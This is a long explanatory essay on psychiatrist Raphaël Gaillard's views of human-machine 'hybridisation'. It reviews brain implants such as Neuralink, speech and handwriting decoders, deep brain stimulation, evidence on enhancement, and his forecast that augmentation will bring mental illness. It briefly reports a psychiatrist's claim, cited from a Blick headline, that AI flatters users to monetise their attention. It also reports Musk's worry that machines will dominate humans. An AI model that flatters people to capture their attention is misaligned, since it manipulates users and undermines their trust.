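# Raphaël Gaillard on brain-computer interfaces, Neuralink and human enhancement

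## Who Raphaël Gaillard is and what he means by hybridisation

Raphaël Gaillard is a French psychiatrist and neuroscientist. He is professor of psychiatry at Université Paris Cité and runs the university hospital department at Sainte-Anne, a psychiatric hospital in Paris. In January 2024 he published *L'Homme augmenté* ("Augmented man"), an essay on what happens to people when they join their brains to machines. He calls this hybridisation. The term covers brain electrodes and mobile phones, and he applies it as far back as the invention of writing. He expects people to merge with their technology rather than compete with it, and some of them to fall ill as a result.

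### Training and career

The fullest account of Gaillard's career is *Réponse de M. Pascal Ory au discours de M. Raphaël Gaillard*, the speech in which the historian Pascal Ory welcomed him into the Académie française, the body that compiles the official dictionary of French. Gaillard was born in Paris in 1976 and has French and Swiss nationality. His father is a Jungian psychoanalyst, and his mother is a teacher of German who helped to translate Jung. He practised the violin for four hours a day until he gave up the idea of a musical career at about fourteen. He later chose medicine, and also won a place at the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective institutions, through a competition that offered four places in biology and chemistry. There he moved from biochemistry to economics and then to cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, thought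 and decisions.

Gaillard worked in infectious diseases, intensive care and the emergency ambulance service as a junior doctor before settling on psychiatry. The neuroscientist Lionel Naccache supervised both his medical thesis and his doctorate in neuroscience. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, dates the medical degree to 2004 and the doctorate to 2007. By then he had published research on reading. One result, as Ory summarised it, was that a patch of cortex on the left side of the brain plays a causal role in recognising written words. Another was that a word's meaning can alter activity in the brain's emotional regions without the person being aware of it. Gaillard later studied how ketamine affects the beliefs people adopt. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that temporarily blocks communication between certain neurons.

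Gaillard became a professor and senior hospital doctor in 2012. His department has 190 beds and treats about 12,000 patients a year. None of the research Ory listed concerns brain implants. Gaillard therefore draws on his own practice and experiments when he writes about mental illness, drugs and reading, but his knowledge of implants, though good, comes from reading about other people's trials.

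The Académie elected him on 25 April 2024, three months after the book came out, and he became its youngest member. He took the seat that former president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had held. The ceremony took place on 22 May 2025, according to the photo agency ImageLink Global.

### The book and its reception

*L'Homme augmenté* has three parts, according to a 2024 review in the French foresight journal *Futuribles*. The first person Gaillard mentions after the introduction is Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink is developing a brain implant. Musk has argued that people can avoid domination by machines only by joining their brains to computers. In the first and longest part, Gaillard surveys what such devices can already do for patients who have lost movement, speech or memory. The devices are, in Gaillard's account, one of several ways to change what a brain can do, along with stimulation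 that strengthens or weakens memories, stimulants from coffee to Ritalin, psychedelic drugs, and sleep.

The second part is about the consequences of implants. Gaillard expects them to be expensive, so few people will have them, and a company that goes bankrupt will leave its customers with equipment that nobody maintains. An artificial retina might sharpen sight but not hearing, which would put the senses out of balance. His largest worry comes from his own profession. He foresees an epidemic of mental disorders among people whose brains cannot cope with the additions. In the third part he turns to literature and, around page 245 by Ory's count, states what he calls his central hypothesis, that reading and writing were humanity's first great hybridisation and can prepare people for the next.

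Readers received the book warmly. The Futuribles reviewer thought the third part the most original and was mildly surprised by how much space psychedelics take up, but recommended the whole book to anyone interested in AI or alarmed by it. Couchepin (2024), a former member of the Swiss government, praised Gaillard in his column *Pascal Couchepin's reading* for treating the subject "calmly and humanistically". Ory was even more enthusiastic, but he was giving a speech welcoming Gaillard to the Académie, where harsh criticism is unlikely. Neither Ory nor the Futuribles reviewer compared what Gaillard writes about implants with the results of clinical trials. Their praise is good evidence that he writes well and has an interesting argument, but it does little to show that his forecasts are right.

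### From the wheel to the implant

Gaillard explains hybridisation most plainly in two interviews. Cathy Premer, who edits a magazine in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana, conducted the more recent one after he gave a talk there, which the resort's *Swiss Made Culture* programme lists for 6 March 2026. The interview appeared as *Moins on est connectés après l'avoir été, mieux on se sent…* ("The less connected we are after having been connected, the better we feel") in the summer–autumn 2026 issue of Crans-Montana Life. Le Quotidien du Médecin published the earlier interview after his election in April 2024 and no later than 1 May 2025, before his formal reception.

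When Premer asked what hybridisation meant, Gaillard began with the wheel. "When humans invent technology, they transform themselves," he answered, and he said the wheel changed the course of humanity. He didn't elaborate, but people with carts can trade heavier goods over longer distances, and they acquire occupations, habits and ambitions that nobody had before. People who invent a tool become somewhat different themselves, so it makes little sense to describe humans and their technology separately.

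He then distinguished two degrees of hybridisation. Strong hybridisation, which the magazine's English version renders as "deep", uses implants inside the brain. He stressed that it already exists, and gave the example of a person paralysed in all four limbs who can write on a screen by thought. Weak hybridisation is the tie people already have with connected devices such as their telephones. Others in France also use the word. *L'humain augmenté* (Rozenbaum, 2024), an article in the magazine of the national medical research institute Inserm, applies it to the joining of human and machine, and mentions Musk's hopes of enlarging memory or even uploading thought. Gaillard uses it more broadly, since for him a person needs no surgery to be a hybrid.

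### Why he puts transformation before replacement

Gaillard told Premer that AI would upend the labour market, but that the transformation of human beings was a greater issue than their replacement. According to SCAI's *The augmented man* (2025), the title of a lecture he gave in Paris on 9 January 2025 presented the same alternative as "confrontation or hybridization". The catalogue summary of Gaillard's *L'homme augmenté* (2024) says that people will use AI as they now use smartphones, everywhere and all the time, and may eventually incorporate it. On this view, the task is to make the merger succeed rather than to compete with AI.

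His most concrete example is medicine. He suggested to Le Quotidien du Médecin that as AI takes over routine procedures and reasoning, the doctor's role could shift towards its more human side. Patients now arrive at the consultation having already questioned ChatGPT, and the doctor has to learn to put what they have gathered into context and order. Both doctor and patient have changed what they know and what they do, but counting lost jobs would miss this because the doctor still has a job.

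The change need not be an improvement. Gaillard told Premer that people "augmented by AI" were beginning to show mental overload, more cognitive fatigue and a kind of existential vertigo. He cited no study. Earlier in the same conversation, when discussing young people's mental health, he had explained that establishing a cause in medicine requires comparing two groups, one exposed and one not, with no confounding factor. By that standard, his remark about AI is only a clinician's impression.

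He has since raised a related worry as co-chair of a French commission of nine experts on the risks of generative AI, which delivered its report to President Emmanuel Macron on 10 November 2026 after 55 hearings. More than half of French people now use generative AI, and nearly 70% of those aged 15 to 24 do so regularly, according to Blick's *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026). Gaillard named cognitive weakening as the first concern, because people never acquire the skills they hand over to the software. The commission did not treat this as inevitable. In its report, which the Élysée published, it also described educational benefits, which it said depend on how companies design the tools and how people use them.

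This is reasonable as an argument about priorities, since replacement affects the people whose work a machine can do, whereas weak hybridisation affects nearly everyone with a phone. But the two are less separate than Gaillard's contrast suggests. One employee who works quickly with AI may do what three did before, so the employer replaces two workers by transforming one. The contrast also assumes that somebody is using the machine. When software does a whole job by itself, there is no user to hybridise, and the question is again whether the machine replaces people.

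### The vocabulary of neurotechnology

Neurotechnology means any device that measures or changes the activity of the nervous system. Nerve cells signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, and a recording device picks up traces of those pulses through electrodes. A computer program learns which patterns of activity go with which attempted action by training on examples of what the person was attempting. If the system then turns the patterns into commands for a machine, it is a brain-computer interface. The paralysed person in Gaillard's example uses one. In a typical design, the person tries to write or speak, electrodes pick up activity in the areas that control those movements, and the program puts the letters on a screen. Decoding an attempted movement is much narrower than reading thoughts.

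Stimulation works in the other direction, sending signals into the brain. Electrodes deliver small currents, or a coil held against the head produces a changing magnetic field, and nearby nerve cells fire more, less, or in a different rhythm. A stimulator need not decode anything, because doctors can adjust the current until a symptom eases without knowing what the patient is thinking or trying to do. Some experimental systems both record from the brain to move a robotic arm and stimulate the area that registers touch, so that the user feels what the arm is holding.

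Either kind of device can work inside or outside the skull. A cap of electrodes on the scalp records brain activity without surgery, but bone and skin blur the signal. Electrodes in the brain pick up much finer detail, but implanting them requires an operation that risks bleeding and infection, and the patient then depends for years on hardware that may fail.

Repair restores a function lost to illness or injury, while augmentation raises the abilities of a healthy person, though both may use identical hardware. The Futuribles reviewer reports that Gaillard sees a continuum between them, with the qualification that a repair involves only part of the brain, so a healthy person would gain in only one narrow respect. The continuum applies to the equipment but not necessarily to the benefit. A device that produces twenty words a minute helps someone who cannot speak enormously, but it is no use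 to a healthy speaker, who manages well over a hundred.

### A cochlear implant, a telephone and a book

Gaillard applies the word "hybridisation" to restored hearing, telephones and books. Comparing the three is a fair way to judge how useful the word is.

Gaillard defined strong hybridisation by implants in the brain and immediately gave restored hearing as an example. The usual device for restoring hearing, the cochlear implant, uses stimulation for repair, but it is not inside the brain and so falls outside his definition. It has a microphone and a processor, worn on the head, and a string of electrodes in the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear. The processor splits sound into bands of pitch, and the electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve to match. Speech often sounds crude at first and becomes clearer over weeks or months as the brain learns the new code. Surgeons sometimes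 place electrodes on the brainstem of people whose auditory nerve does not work, and those would meet his definition. A definition based on direct contact with the nervous system would fit his examples better.

A telephone reaches the brain only through the eyes, ears and fingers. It changes the division of labour between owner and device, since the owner stops memorising numbers and routes. A book also reaches the brain through the eyes, but only after years of schooling, and learning to read changes the brain region that Gaillard studied in his early research. He described the book to Le Quotidien du Médecin as the first external hard disk: the writer stores knowledge outside the body, and the reader takes it back in. So a book may alter the brain more deeply than a telephone does, even though it contains no electronics.

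Each of the three carries an ability or a piece of knowledge across the boundary of the body, and works well only once the user's brain has adapted to it. Gaillard needs this similarity to draw lessons about implants from the history of reading. But violins and spectacles share it too, and it is hard to think of any tool to which a practised user has not adapted. The word "hybridisation" alone excludes almost nothing, so a benefit or harm found in one kind of hybrid should not be expected in another without new evidence.

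"Strong" and "weak" separate the implant from the telephone and the book by where the device sits, but they don't describe what a person loses when the object is taken away. Someone who loses the implant stops hearing at once. Someone who loses the telephone loses whatever it stored, and is left without any skill they never learned because the telephone supplied it. Someone who loses the book can still read, and remembers a good part of what was in it. Gaillard's warning about delegated skills depends on this difference between the telephone and the book.

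## What implants and brain stimulation can do for patients

Gaillard bases his case for strong hybridisation on what implants already do for patients. The examples he gave Premer were writing by thought and restored hearing. His book also deals with lost movement, where the most famous result is a paralysed man who walked again. Hearing implants are routine surgery, but only a few dozen volunteers have written by thought, and the walking result comes from one man.

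### Writing by thought

A spinal cord injury cuts the route between brain and muscles but leaves the brain's movement areas largely intact. When someone with a paralysed hand tries to write, neurons still fire in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls voluntary movement. Electrodes there can pick up these signals even though they don't reach the hand.

Willett and colleagues were the first to decode handwriting this way, in 2021, according to *An EEG dataset for handwriting imagery decoding of Chinese character strokes*. Their single participant had a spinal cord injury, and the electrodes were in the part of his motor cortex that controls the hand. The researchers first asked him to try to write letters they had chosen, so they knew which brain activity went with which letter. They used these examples to train a recurrent neural network, a type of program that processes a signal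 in sequence and uses what came earlier to interpret what comes next.

He then tried to write sentences as if he were holding a pen. The computer measured the activity at each electrode in short time steps and passed the measurements to the network. At each step, the network estimated whether he had begun a new character and which of 31 characters it was (26 letters and five symbols). When the estimate was strong enough, the character appeared on the screen.

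According to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, he wrote 90 characters a minute, or about 18 words, with 94% accuracy, which automatic correction raised to over 99%. Earlier patients, who steered a cursor to one letter after another, had averaged 39 characters a minute. Handwriting is easier to decode because each letter has its own sequence of curves and changes of speed, while moving a cursor to different keys produces similar activity in the motor cortex.

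A typing system has since beaten the handwriting record. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), two paralysed people typed on a standard keyboard layout by attempting finger movements. The system needed as few as 30 practice sentences. One participant reached 110 characters a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words, according to NR Times' *Tech enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis*. The other reached 47, according to Nature Asia (2026), so a new patient should not yet expect the record speed.

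The faster typist began at 30 to 40 characters a minute. His speed rose with practice while the decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy held steady, according to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*. The researchers recalibrated the decoder each day, but only to correct for drift in the signals. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the man's own learning. This supports a claim that Futuribles attributes to Gaillard's book, that the brain assimilates the prosthesis.

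Decoding attempted speech is faster still. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He was paralysed and could no longer speak clearly. Surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes each in the brain area that controls the speech muscles. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimated which speech sound he was attempting, and a language model then picked the most likely words from a 125,000-word vocabulary. A second decoder let him move a mouse pointer by imagining movements of his right hand.

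Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, and he kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words through the implant at an average of 56 a minute, which is faster than most people type on a phone but slower than the median conversation, which is closer to 160.

When the researchers gave him sentences to repeat, the latest decoder got 99.2% of words right. His own conversation is a better guide to living with the device. There, he marked 53% of sentences as entirely correct at once, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% mostly correct. The two results are compatible because a twenty-word sentence has twenty chances for an error, he often ran several sentences together, and he marked strictly.

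Gaillard's claim about writing is therefore correct, and rather modest by the standards of 2026, but the evidence comes from very few people. The 2025 review *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* found 15 studies of electrodes placed in the cortex for communication, covering 29 cases. None of the experiments described here had a control group, but they hardly needed one, because a man who cannot move his hands would not begin typing by chance. There are too few cases to tell how often the implant fails, or for whom.

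### Hearing again

The cochlear implant is by far the oldest of these devices. Researchers developed the first in 1961, and companies began selling them in the 1980s, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Brain implants*. Hervé Chneiweiss, who chairs Inserm's ethics committee, told Le Quotidien du Médecin that cochlear implants and deep brain stimulators together had significantly improved the lives of more than a million people.

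Cochlear implants do not fully restore hearing. Adults who lost their hearing after learning to talk can often follow conversation in a quiet room, and many can use the telephone. Noisy restaurants remain difficult, and music often sounds poor. Children born deaf do best when surgeons operate in the first years of life, while the brain is still learning to process sound. Adults who have never heard usually gain much less, because how well a patient can interpret the implant's signal depends on what their brain has already learned.

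Cochlear implants also don't have to decode the patient's intentions. Their success over forty years shows that people can live with electrodes for decades, but it is weak evidence of how soon a device for writing or walking will become routine.

### Walking again

In 2023 the group led by the neuroscientist Grégoire Courtine and the neurosurgeon Jocelyne Bloch in Lausanne connected a paralysed man's brain to his spinal cord. They used a wireless recording implant from Clinatec, a research centre in Grenoble. Its electrodes lie on the membrane covering the brain and do not penetrate the tissue. When the man tried to take a step, the implant sent his brain signals to a computer in a backpack, which worked out the movement he intended. The computer then sent pulses through a second set of electrodes, over the spinal cord below the injury, to activate his leg muscles. *Neuralink's brain-computer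 interfaces* (2025) calls this "digital bridge" probably the most successful case so far.

Lorach and colleagues, who published the result, reported that the man's spinal cord injury was incomplete and that he had already regained some ability to step, using a walker, in an earlier trial of spinal stimulation alone. With the bridge, he could decide when to move each leg, and he could stand, walk and climb stairs. After training, he could also walk with crutches when the system was off. Some nerve fibres had survived his accident, and practice with the bridge probably made them more useful.

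One paralysed man can walk with the help of implants, but this does not mean that paralysed people in general can. Someone whose spinal cord is completely severed has no surviving fibres to strengthen. Fabien Wagner, a French researcher who develops neurotechnology, called the Lausanne result a technological feat in his preface to Kaddour Robin's *Implants cérébraux* (2025), but warned that such systems needed an enormous amount of work before patients could use them routinely without outside supervision.

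### Neuralink's device and its trials

Neuralink's implant, the N1, sits in the skull and records from 1,024 electrodes, 16 on each of 64 flexible threads. The threads are thinner than a hair, so a surgical robot inserts them into the cortex. The implant sends its data by radio and charges wirelessly, so no cable passes through the skin.

The first recipient was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed in a diving accident eight years earlier. He received the device in January 2024 and was soon playing chess and Mario Kart with it. In one week he used it for 69 hours. Researchers score cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed and accuracy in hitting targets on a grid. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that Arbaugh scored 4.6 in his first session, a record for a brain-computer interface, and later 8.0. The company's engineers score about 10 with a mouse.

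In the weeks after surgery, some of the threads slid out of Arbaugh's brain. His score fell to about 2 bits per second, then returned to around 8 after Neuralink made the software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons. The company did not say how many threads had moved, but Arbaugh put the share at 85%, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. If he was right, about ten threads remained in place, with some 150 electrodes between them, fewer than the 256 in Card's participant. The recovery in his score therefore suggests that good software mattered more to his record than the implant's unusually large number of electrodes.

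For the second patient, Alex, the surgeons reduced brain movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink reported that none of his threads had retracted a month later, though a month is too short to show whether they will stay in place for years. Alex controlled a cursor within five minutes of connecting the device, and on the second day he designed a mount for its charger, which he then had 3D printed.

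Seven British patients received Neuralink's implant between October and December 2025 in an early study of whether it is safe and works, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By late November 2026, more than 30 people had taken part in the company's trials worldwide. The American regulator, the FDA, then allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, a trial for people with ALS, as Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. LINK is a pivotal trial, which companies run to support an application to sell a device. Neuralink has not announced how many people the trial will include or how long it will last, and doctors still cannot prescribe the implant.

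Much of this had been done before Neuralink. In 1998 a man left totally paralysed by a stroke learned to move a cursor through an implant, and the American BrainGate group began its human trials in 2004. In 2014 Ian Burkhart closed his paralysed hand by thinking about it, as he told Euronews (2023). According to Mass General Brigham, Neuralink has also licensed Stanford University patents whose inventors include two leading academic researchers in the field, Sergey Stavisky and Francis Willett. Neuralink's own contribution is the engineering: a small wireless implant, many more electrodes, and a robot to place them.

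Erwan Bézard, who directs a neuroscience institute in Bordeaux, made a similar judgement in February 2024, telling Le Quotidien du Médecin that the device was a technical advance rather than a conceptual one. He added that existing methods gave the same result less invasively, referring to electrodes that rest outside the brain's covering membrane. Card's results, which came from electrodes inside the cortex, weaken that second claim. Other teams had already decoded speech faster, at 62 and 78 words a minute, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. But no earlier speech system had been so accurate over so many months of independent use at home.

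Gaillard does not discuss Neuralink in his interviews with Premer or Le Quotidien du Médecin, and the Futuribles reviewer reports no opinion from Gaillard on the device itself.

### Stimulation in neurology and psychiatry

The most common implants inside the brain are stimulators. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon passes thin electrodes into a structure well below the cortex and connects them to a pacemaker-like pulse generator under the skin. Alim-Louis Benabid's team in Grenoble first treated a Parkinson's patient this way in 1987. The current disrupts abnormal activity in the circuits that control movement. Tremor and stiffness often ease as soon as the doctor finds the right setting, but the disease continues to progress.

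Psychiatrists have tried the same technique on circuits involved in mood and compulsion. They usually say a patient has responded if the symptom score falls by about half in depression, or by about a third in obsessive-compulsive disorder. The results for obsessive-compulsive disorder are encouraging. In 2022, Gadot and colleagues pooled 34 studies of 352 patients whom other treatments had failed, and about two thirds responded. Many of those studies had no comparison group, but people severely ill for decades seldom improve that much on their own.

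Depression has proved harder to treat. Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) implanted electrodes in 90 patients and left the current off in a third of them. After six months, 20% of those receiving stimulation had responded, against 17% of the others. About half the patients had responded after two years, but by then everyone was receiving stimulation and knew it. It is therefore unclear from the trial whether the treatment works slowly or whether the later figure reflects the natural course of the illness and two years of close attention from a specialist team.

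Magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head and requires no operation. Patients typically come for daily sessions over four to six weeks. Blumberger and colleagues (2018) compared a shorter and a longer version in 414 people with depression that drugs had not relieved. Nearly half of each group responded, which suggests that the shorter version works about as well as the longer one. Because both groups received real stimulation, the trial is weaker evidence of how much of the benefit is a placebo effect. Carmi and colleagues (2019) compared real stimulation with a sham treatment in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and found that 38% responded to the real stimulation and 11% to the sham.

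These treatments ought to interest Gaillard more than any other neurotechnology, because he is a psychiatrist and an electrode deep in the brain is a clear example of what he calls strong hybridisation. Yet neither interview mentions them, and the only use of stimulation that the Futuribles reviewer reports from the book concerns memory.

The evidence for repair is weakest for memory. Chneiweiss told Polytechnique Insights that small electric shocks to the hippocampus, a structure that helps to form memories, improve recall of what a person learns immediately afterwards. Wagner writes in the preface that researchers generally detect such effects by averaging over a group under tightly controlled conditions, and that nothing yet restores a person's memory on the spot.

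### Surgery, signal loss and the manufacturer

The surgical risks are best known from deep brain stimulation, where bleeding in the brain affects roughly one or two patients in a hundred, and infection somewhat more. Devices with wires through the skin add a lasting risk of infection, because bacteria can follow the wire inwards. Card's participant has such wires, and his carers need about 20 minutes each day to connect him. A fully implanted device like Neuralink's closes that route, but a surgeon has to operate again to replace a failed part.

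The signal can also deteriorate. Stiff electrodes injure the tissue around them, and scar tissue gradually insulates them from the neurons. Guillaume Charvet, who runs the brain-computer interface programme at France's atomic energy commission, told Le Quotidien du Médecin that early penetrating devices lasted only weeks. Flexible electrodes do less damage, but water eventually seeps into them, and wireless transmission warms the surrounding tissue, as Clément Hébert, an implant specialist in Grenoble, explained to Polytechnique Insights.

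Even with healthy electrodes, the brain activity that corresponds to a given sound or movement shifts from day to day. Card's team handled this by recalibrating the speech decoder in the background while the man talked. His case shows that penetrating electrodes can now last nearly two years, and another person with ALS used a different implanted interface at home for about seven, according to the review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*. That is good news for people with a progressive disease, but a twenty-year-old with a spinal cord injury needs a device that works for fifty years, or several operations to replace it.

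Finally, a patient depends on whoever supplies the software, spare parts and engineers. Gaillard's warning about bankrupt manufacturers already has a precedent. The American company Second Sight stopped making its retinal implant in 2019 and came close to collapse the following year, leaving more than 350 people with equipment it no longer properly supported. Some had regained a little sight and had nobody to call when the device failed. Losing a working implant would be worse for someone like Card's participant, who uses his to talk to his family and earn his living.

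## Enhancing healthy brains and the price in mental illness

A person who cannot speak or move has good reason to accept brain surgery and years of dependence on a manufacturer. A healthy person needs a different reason, and the best-known one comes from Elon Musk, who argues that people who do not merge with machines will end up at the mercy of machines. Gaillard shares some of this outlook, but he expects the merger to make many people mentally ill.

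### Musk's case for merging

Musk argues that humans pushed other primates into small patches of forest and into zoos after becoming much cleverer than them. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him saying that digital intelligence will surpass biological intelligence by a wide margin, so the same could happen to people. He proposes symbiosis with AI through electrodes in the brain, which he says would also stop governments and large companies from keeping the best intelligence to themselves.

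In August 2024, Musk explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* why symbiosis with AI requires an implant. He says a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, while an AI could send terabits. Even a friendly AI would find this "like talking to a tree". He expects more electrodes to raise the human rate, perhaps to a megabit per second within five years. People would contribute the will to this symbiosis. The cortex, which does the thinking, already works largely to satisfy older brain circuits for emotion and appetite, and Musk suggests that AI might serve people in the same way.

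The bottleneck may be the brain itself rather than its connection to computers, where Musk places it. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that people type, speak and play video games at about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in around a billion bits per second. If the brain is slow to decide what to say or do, most of a faster connection's capacity will go unused. The comparison between AI and the cortex is also weak, because the cortex cannot survive without the rest of the brain, whereas an AI system can run without its user, even if an implant connects them.

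Gaillard agrees with Musk that the merger has begun. Musk calls phones and computers a "tertiary layer" of the mind and says their owners are already cyborgs, which is very close to weak hybridisation. According to Futuribles, Gaillard expects some people with implants to reach new heights, but he is less worried than Musk about machines taking control. The reviewer reports that he responds to this fear by comparing AI to ants looking for food, which don't know what they are doing. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because invasive ants drive out other species without knowing it.

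Musk and Gaillard differ most over mental illness. Musk told Fridman that implants could "probably" solve schizophrenia, whereas Gaillard thinks augmentation will produce new patients.

### What enhancement has achieved so far

"The same technology can serve not only to repair but to augment," Gaillard told Premer. He gave no example of augmentation, and direct evidence of it is hard to get. In France, a doctor who put an implant into a healthy brain would face prosecution, according to CCNE's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026), a joint opinion of two national ethics committees. American approvals cover only experimental use in patients, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. The evidence therefore comes from patients with implants and from healthy volunteers whose brains were stimulated through the skull.

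Of all abilities, Musk has made the boldest promises about speed. According to Fortune (2024), he predicted in August 2024 that someone with a Neuralink implant would beat a professional gamer within a year or two, thanks to faster reactions. A command takes about 20 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the hand, and the muscles need several tens of milliseconds more to press a button. An implant could skip both delays, although the decoder would use up part of the time saved. But people with implants still type, speak and steer a cursor more slowly than healthy people do.

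The best memory results come from people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate their seizures. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) asked 25 of these patients to learn lists of words. A program monitored their brain activity and stimulated part of the temporal lobe only when it predicted that they would forget the word on the screen. The patients recalled about 15% more words than without stimulation. Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in 49 such patients without timing the current to predicted forgetting, and memory got worse. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the improvement in the 2018 study may have been partly a repair rather than an enhancement.

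Researchers can test transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, on healthy people. Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled single-session experiments and found no reliable effect on thinking. Dedoncker and colleagues (2016) pooled 61 studies of stimulation over the front of the brain and found that healthy people responded slightly faster, by 0.10 standard deviations, but no more accurately. At that effect size, the average stimulated person would respond faster than about 54% of unstimulated people, compared with 50% if stimulation had no effect. Drugs do about as well or a little better. Roberts and colleagues (2020) put the overall benefit for healthy adults at 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, and 0.12 for modafinil.

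Older people may gain more. Grover and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people aged 65 to 88 an alternating current for 20 minutes a day on four consecutive days. Those who received the right frequency in the right place remembered word lists better, and the improvement lasted at least a month. The result is promising, but the improvement partly reverses a decline, so it is somewhere between repair and augmentation.

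Improving one ability can also impair another. CCNE warns of this because each region of the cortex constantly interacts with others. Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) observed this in volunteers learning invented symbols for numbers. Stimulating the parietal cortex helped them learn the symbols but made their use of what they had learned less automatic. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex had the opposite effects.

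The committees also note, more generally, that a device that improves a deficit may do nothing for a normal brain. This counts against the continuum that Gaillard sees between repair and augmentation. A healthy circuit may already work about as well as it can, leaving less room for improvement than a damaged one. Gaillard's own qualification, that a healthy person would gain only in one narrow respect, is closer to the evidence, though even that gain is so far small.

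Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, still expects an "otherwise healthy" person to receive the implant in three to four years, according to Current Affairs' *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*. Musk told Fridman he would consider augmenting healthy people only once thousands had used the device for years at minimal risk. Only about fifty people in the world have portable implants, according to Polytechnique Insights. But Musk also wants to give paralysed patients a faster connection than healthy people have ("While we're in there, why not?"), so the first augmented people may be patients.

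### Gaillard's argument

In his most direct warning, Gaillard told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the human brain is powerful because it is complex, and that this complexity brings "bugs", which people experience as mental disorders. He argued that technology that makes the brain more powerful will therefore cause more disorders, and that more people will fall ill each year. Ory quotes him as writing in the book that the brain sometimes "can no longer bear itself" and that people will suffer greatly for augmenting it.

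An earlier article in Le Quotidien du Médecin, written in reply to Musk, explains how the brain's power might lead to illness. A philosopher and a professor of psychiatry who ran a department at Sainte-Anne wrote it, and the professor's description and much of the wording fit Gaillard. People can think about objects that are not in front of them, which lets them plan, imagine and invent. This ability also makes hallucinations and delusions possible, because if these mental representations drift even slightly, a person may no longer be able to tell them from reality.

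The authors presented their prediction as a hypothesis. They expected augmentation to divide people whose minds could bear it from those whose minds could not, and they thought this would be worse than the division between rich and poor that many people feared. The Futuribles reviewer reports the same forecast from Gaillard's book in stronger language, saying that some people will flourish and others will be "reduced to zombies".

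The idea that the human brain has traded reliability for power has some experimental support. In his earlier book, *Un coup de hache dans la tête*, which Ory quotes, Gaillard writes that distant neurons exchange more information in humans than in monkeys, but less reliably. Pryluk and colleagues (2019) found something similar when they compared recordings from single neurons in macaques and in people with epilepsy. The human neurons used a richer range of signals but fired together less, which makes errors harder to correct. The researchers suggested that this might help explain human vulnerability to mental disorders, but they did not measure any disorder.

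### Creativity and psychosis in the Nordic countries

In his earlier book, Gaillard says that madness and creativity are related but not the same. Ory names two researchers whose studies support this, Jon Karlsson in Iceland and Simon Kyaga in Sweden. Karlsson searched the Icelandic *Who's Who* for relatives of psychiatric patients and found that close relatives of people with psychosis appeared more often than chance would predict.

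Kyaga and his colleagues had far more data. In 2011 they used Swedish registers to identify about 300,000 people treated in hospitals for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression. They compared the occupations of these patients and their relatives with those of matched people without the diagnosis, counting artists and scientists as creative. People with bipolar disorder had about 35% higher odds of having a creative occupation. People with schizophrenia were no more likely than others to have one, but their healthy siblings were. Neither people with depression nor their siblings differed from the comparison group.

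The team repeated the work in 2013 with almost 1.2 million patients and a wider range of diagnoses. This time the excess for bipolar disorder was only 8%. But writers were about twice as likely as other people to have bipolar disorder and nearly 50% more likely to kill themselves.

The healthy siblings are the best evidence for Gaillard's view. They share many genes with the patients, so some of the genes that contribute to psychosis may also help people think originally. Power and colleagues (2015) found support for this in Iceland, where members of artists' societies carried slightly more of the common gene variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. But these variants explained 1% or less of the difference between artists and other people.

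Intelligence is a better test of a claim about the brain's power, and the evidence on it mostly goes against Gaillard. Kendler and colleagues (2015) followed 1.2 million Swedish men whose IQ the army had tested at conscription. The risk of schizophrenia was lower with each additional IQ point, across the whole range. The evidence on bipolar disorder is more favourable to his claim. MacCabe and colleagues (2010) found that Swedish pupils with the highest school marks were nearly four times as likely to develop it later as those with average marks, though pupils with the lowest marks also had a raised risk. Some kinds of talent may therefore come with a higher risk of mental illness, mainly bipolar disorder, but greater mental power does not generally bring more illness.

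### Mania and impulse control after brain stimulation

For his final premise, Gaillard needs evidence that adding technology to a brain can make it ill. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease provides some. Temel and colleagues (2006) pooled studies of about 1,400 patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target. About 4% developed mania, a spell of excessive energy and confidence in which people may sleep little and spend recklessly, or its milder form, hypomania. Another 8% became depressed.

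The cause is often only a few millimetres from the intended target. The subthalamic nucleus is about the size of a small bean, and the part that helps control movement is next to a part that belongs to circuits for emotion and reward. Mallet and colleagues (2007) described two patients who became hypomanic when current reached the emotional part and recovered when doctors changed the stimulation. These cases are strong evidence that the current caused the symptoms, because the patients' disease had not changed.

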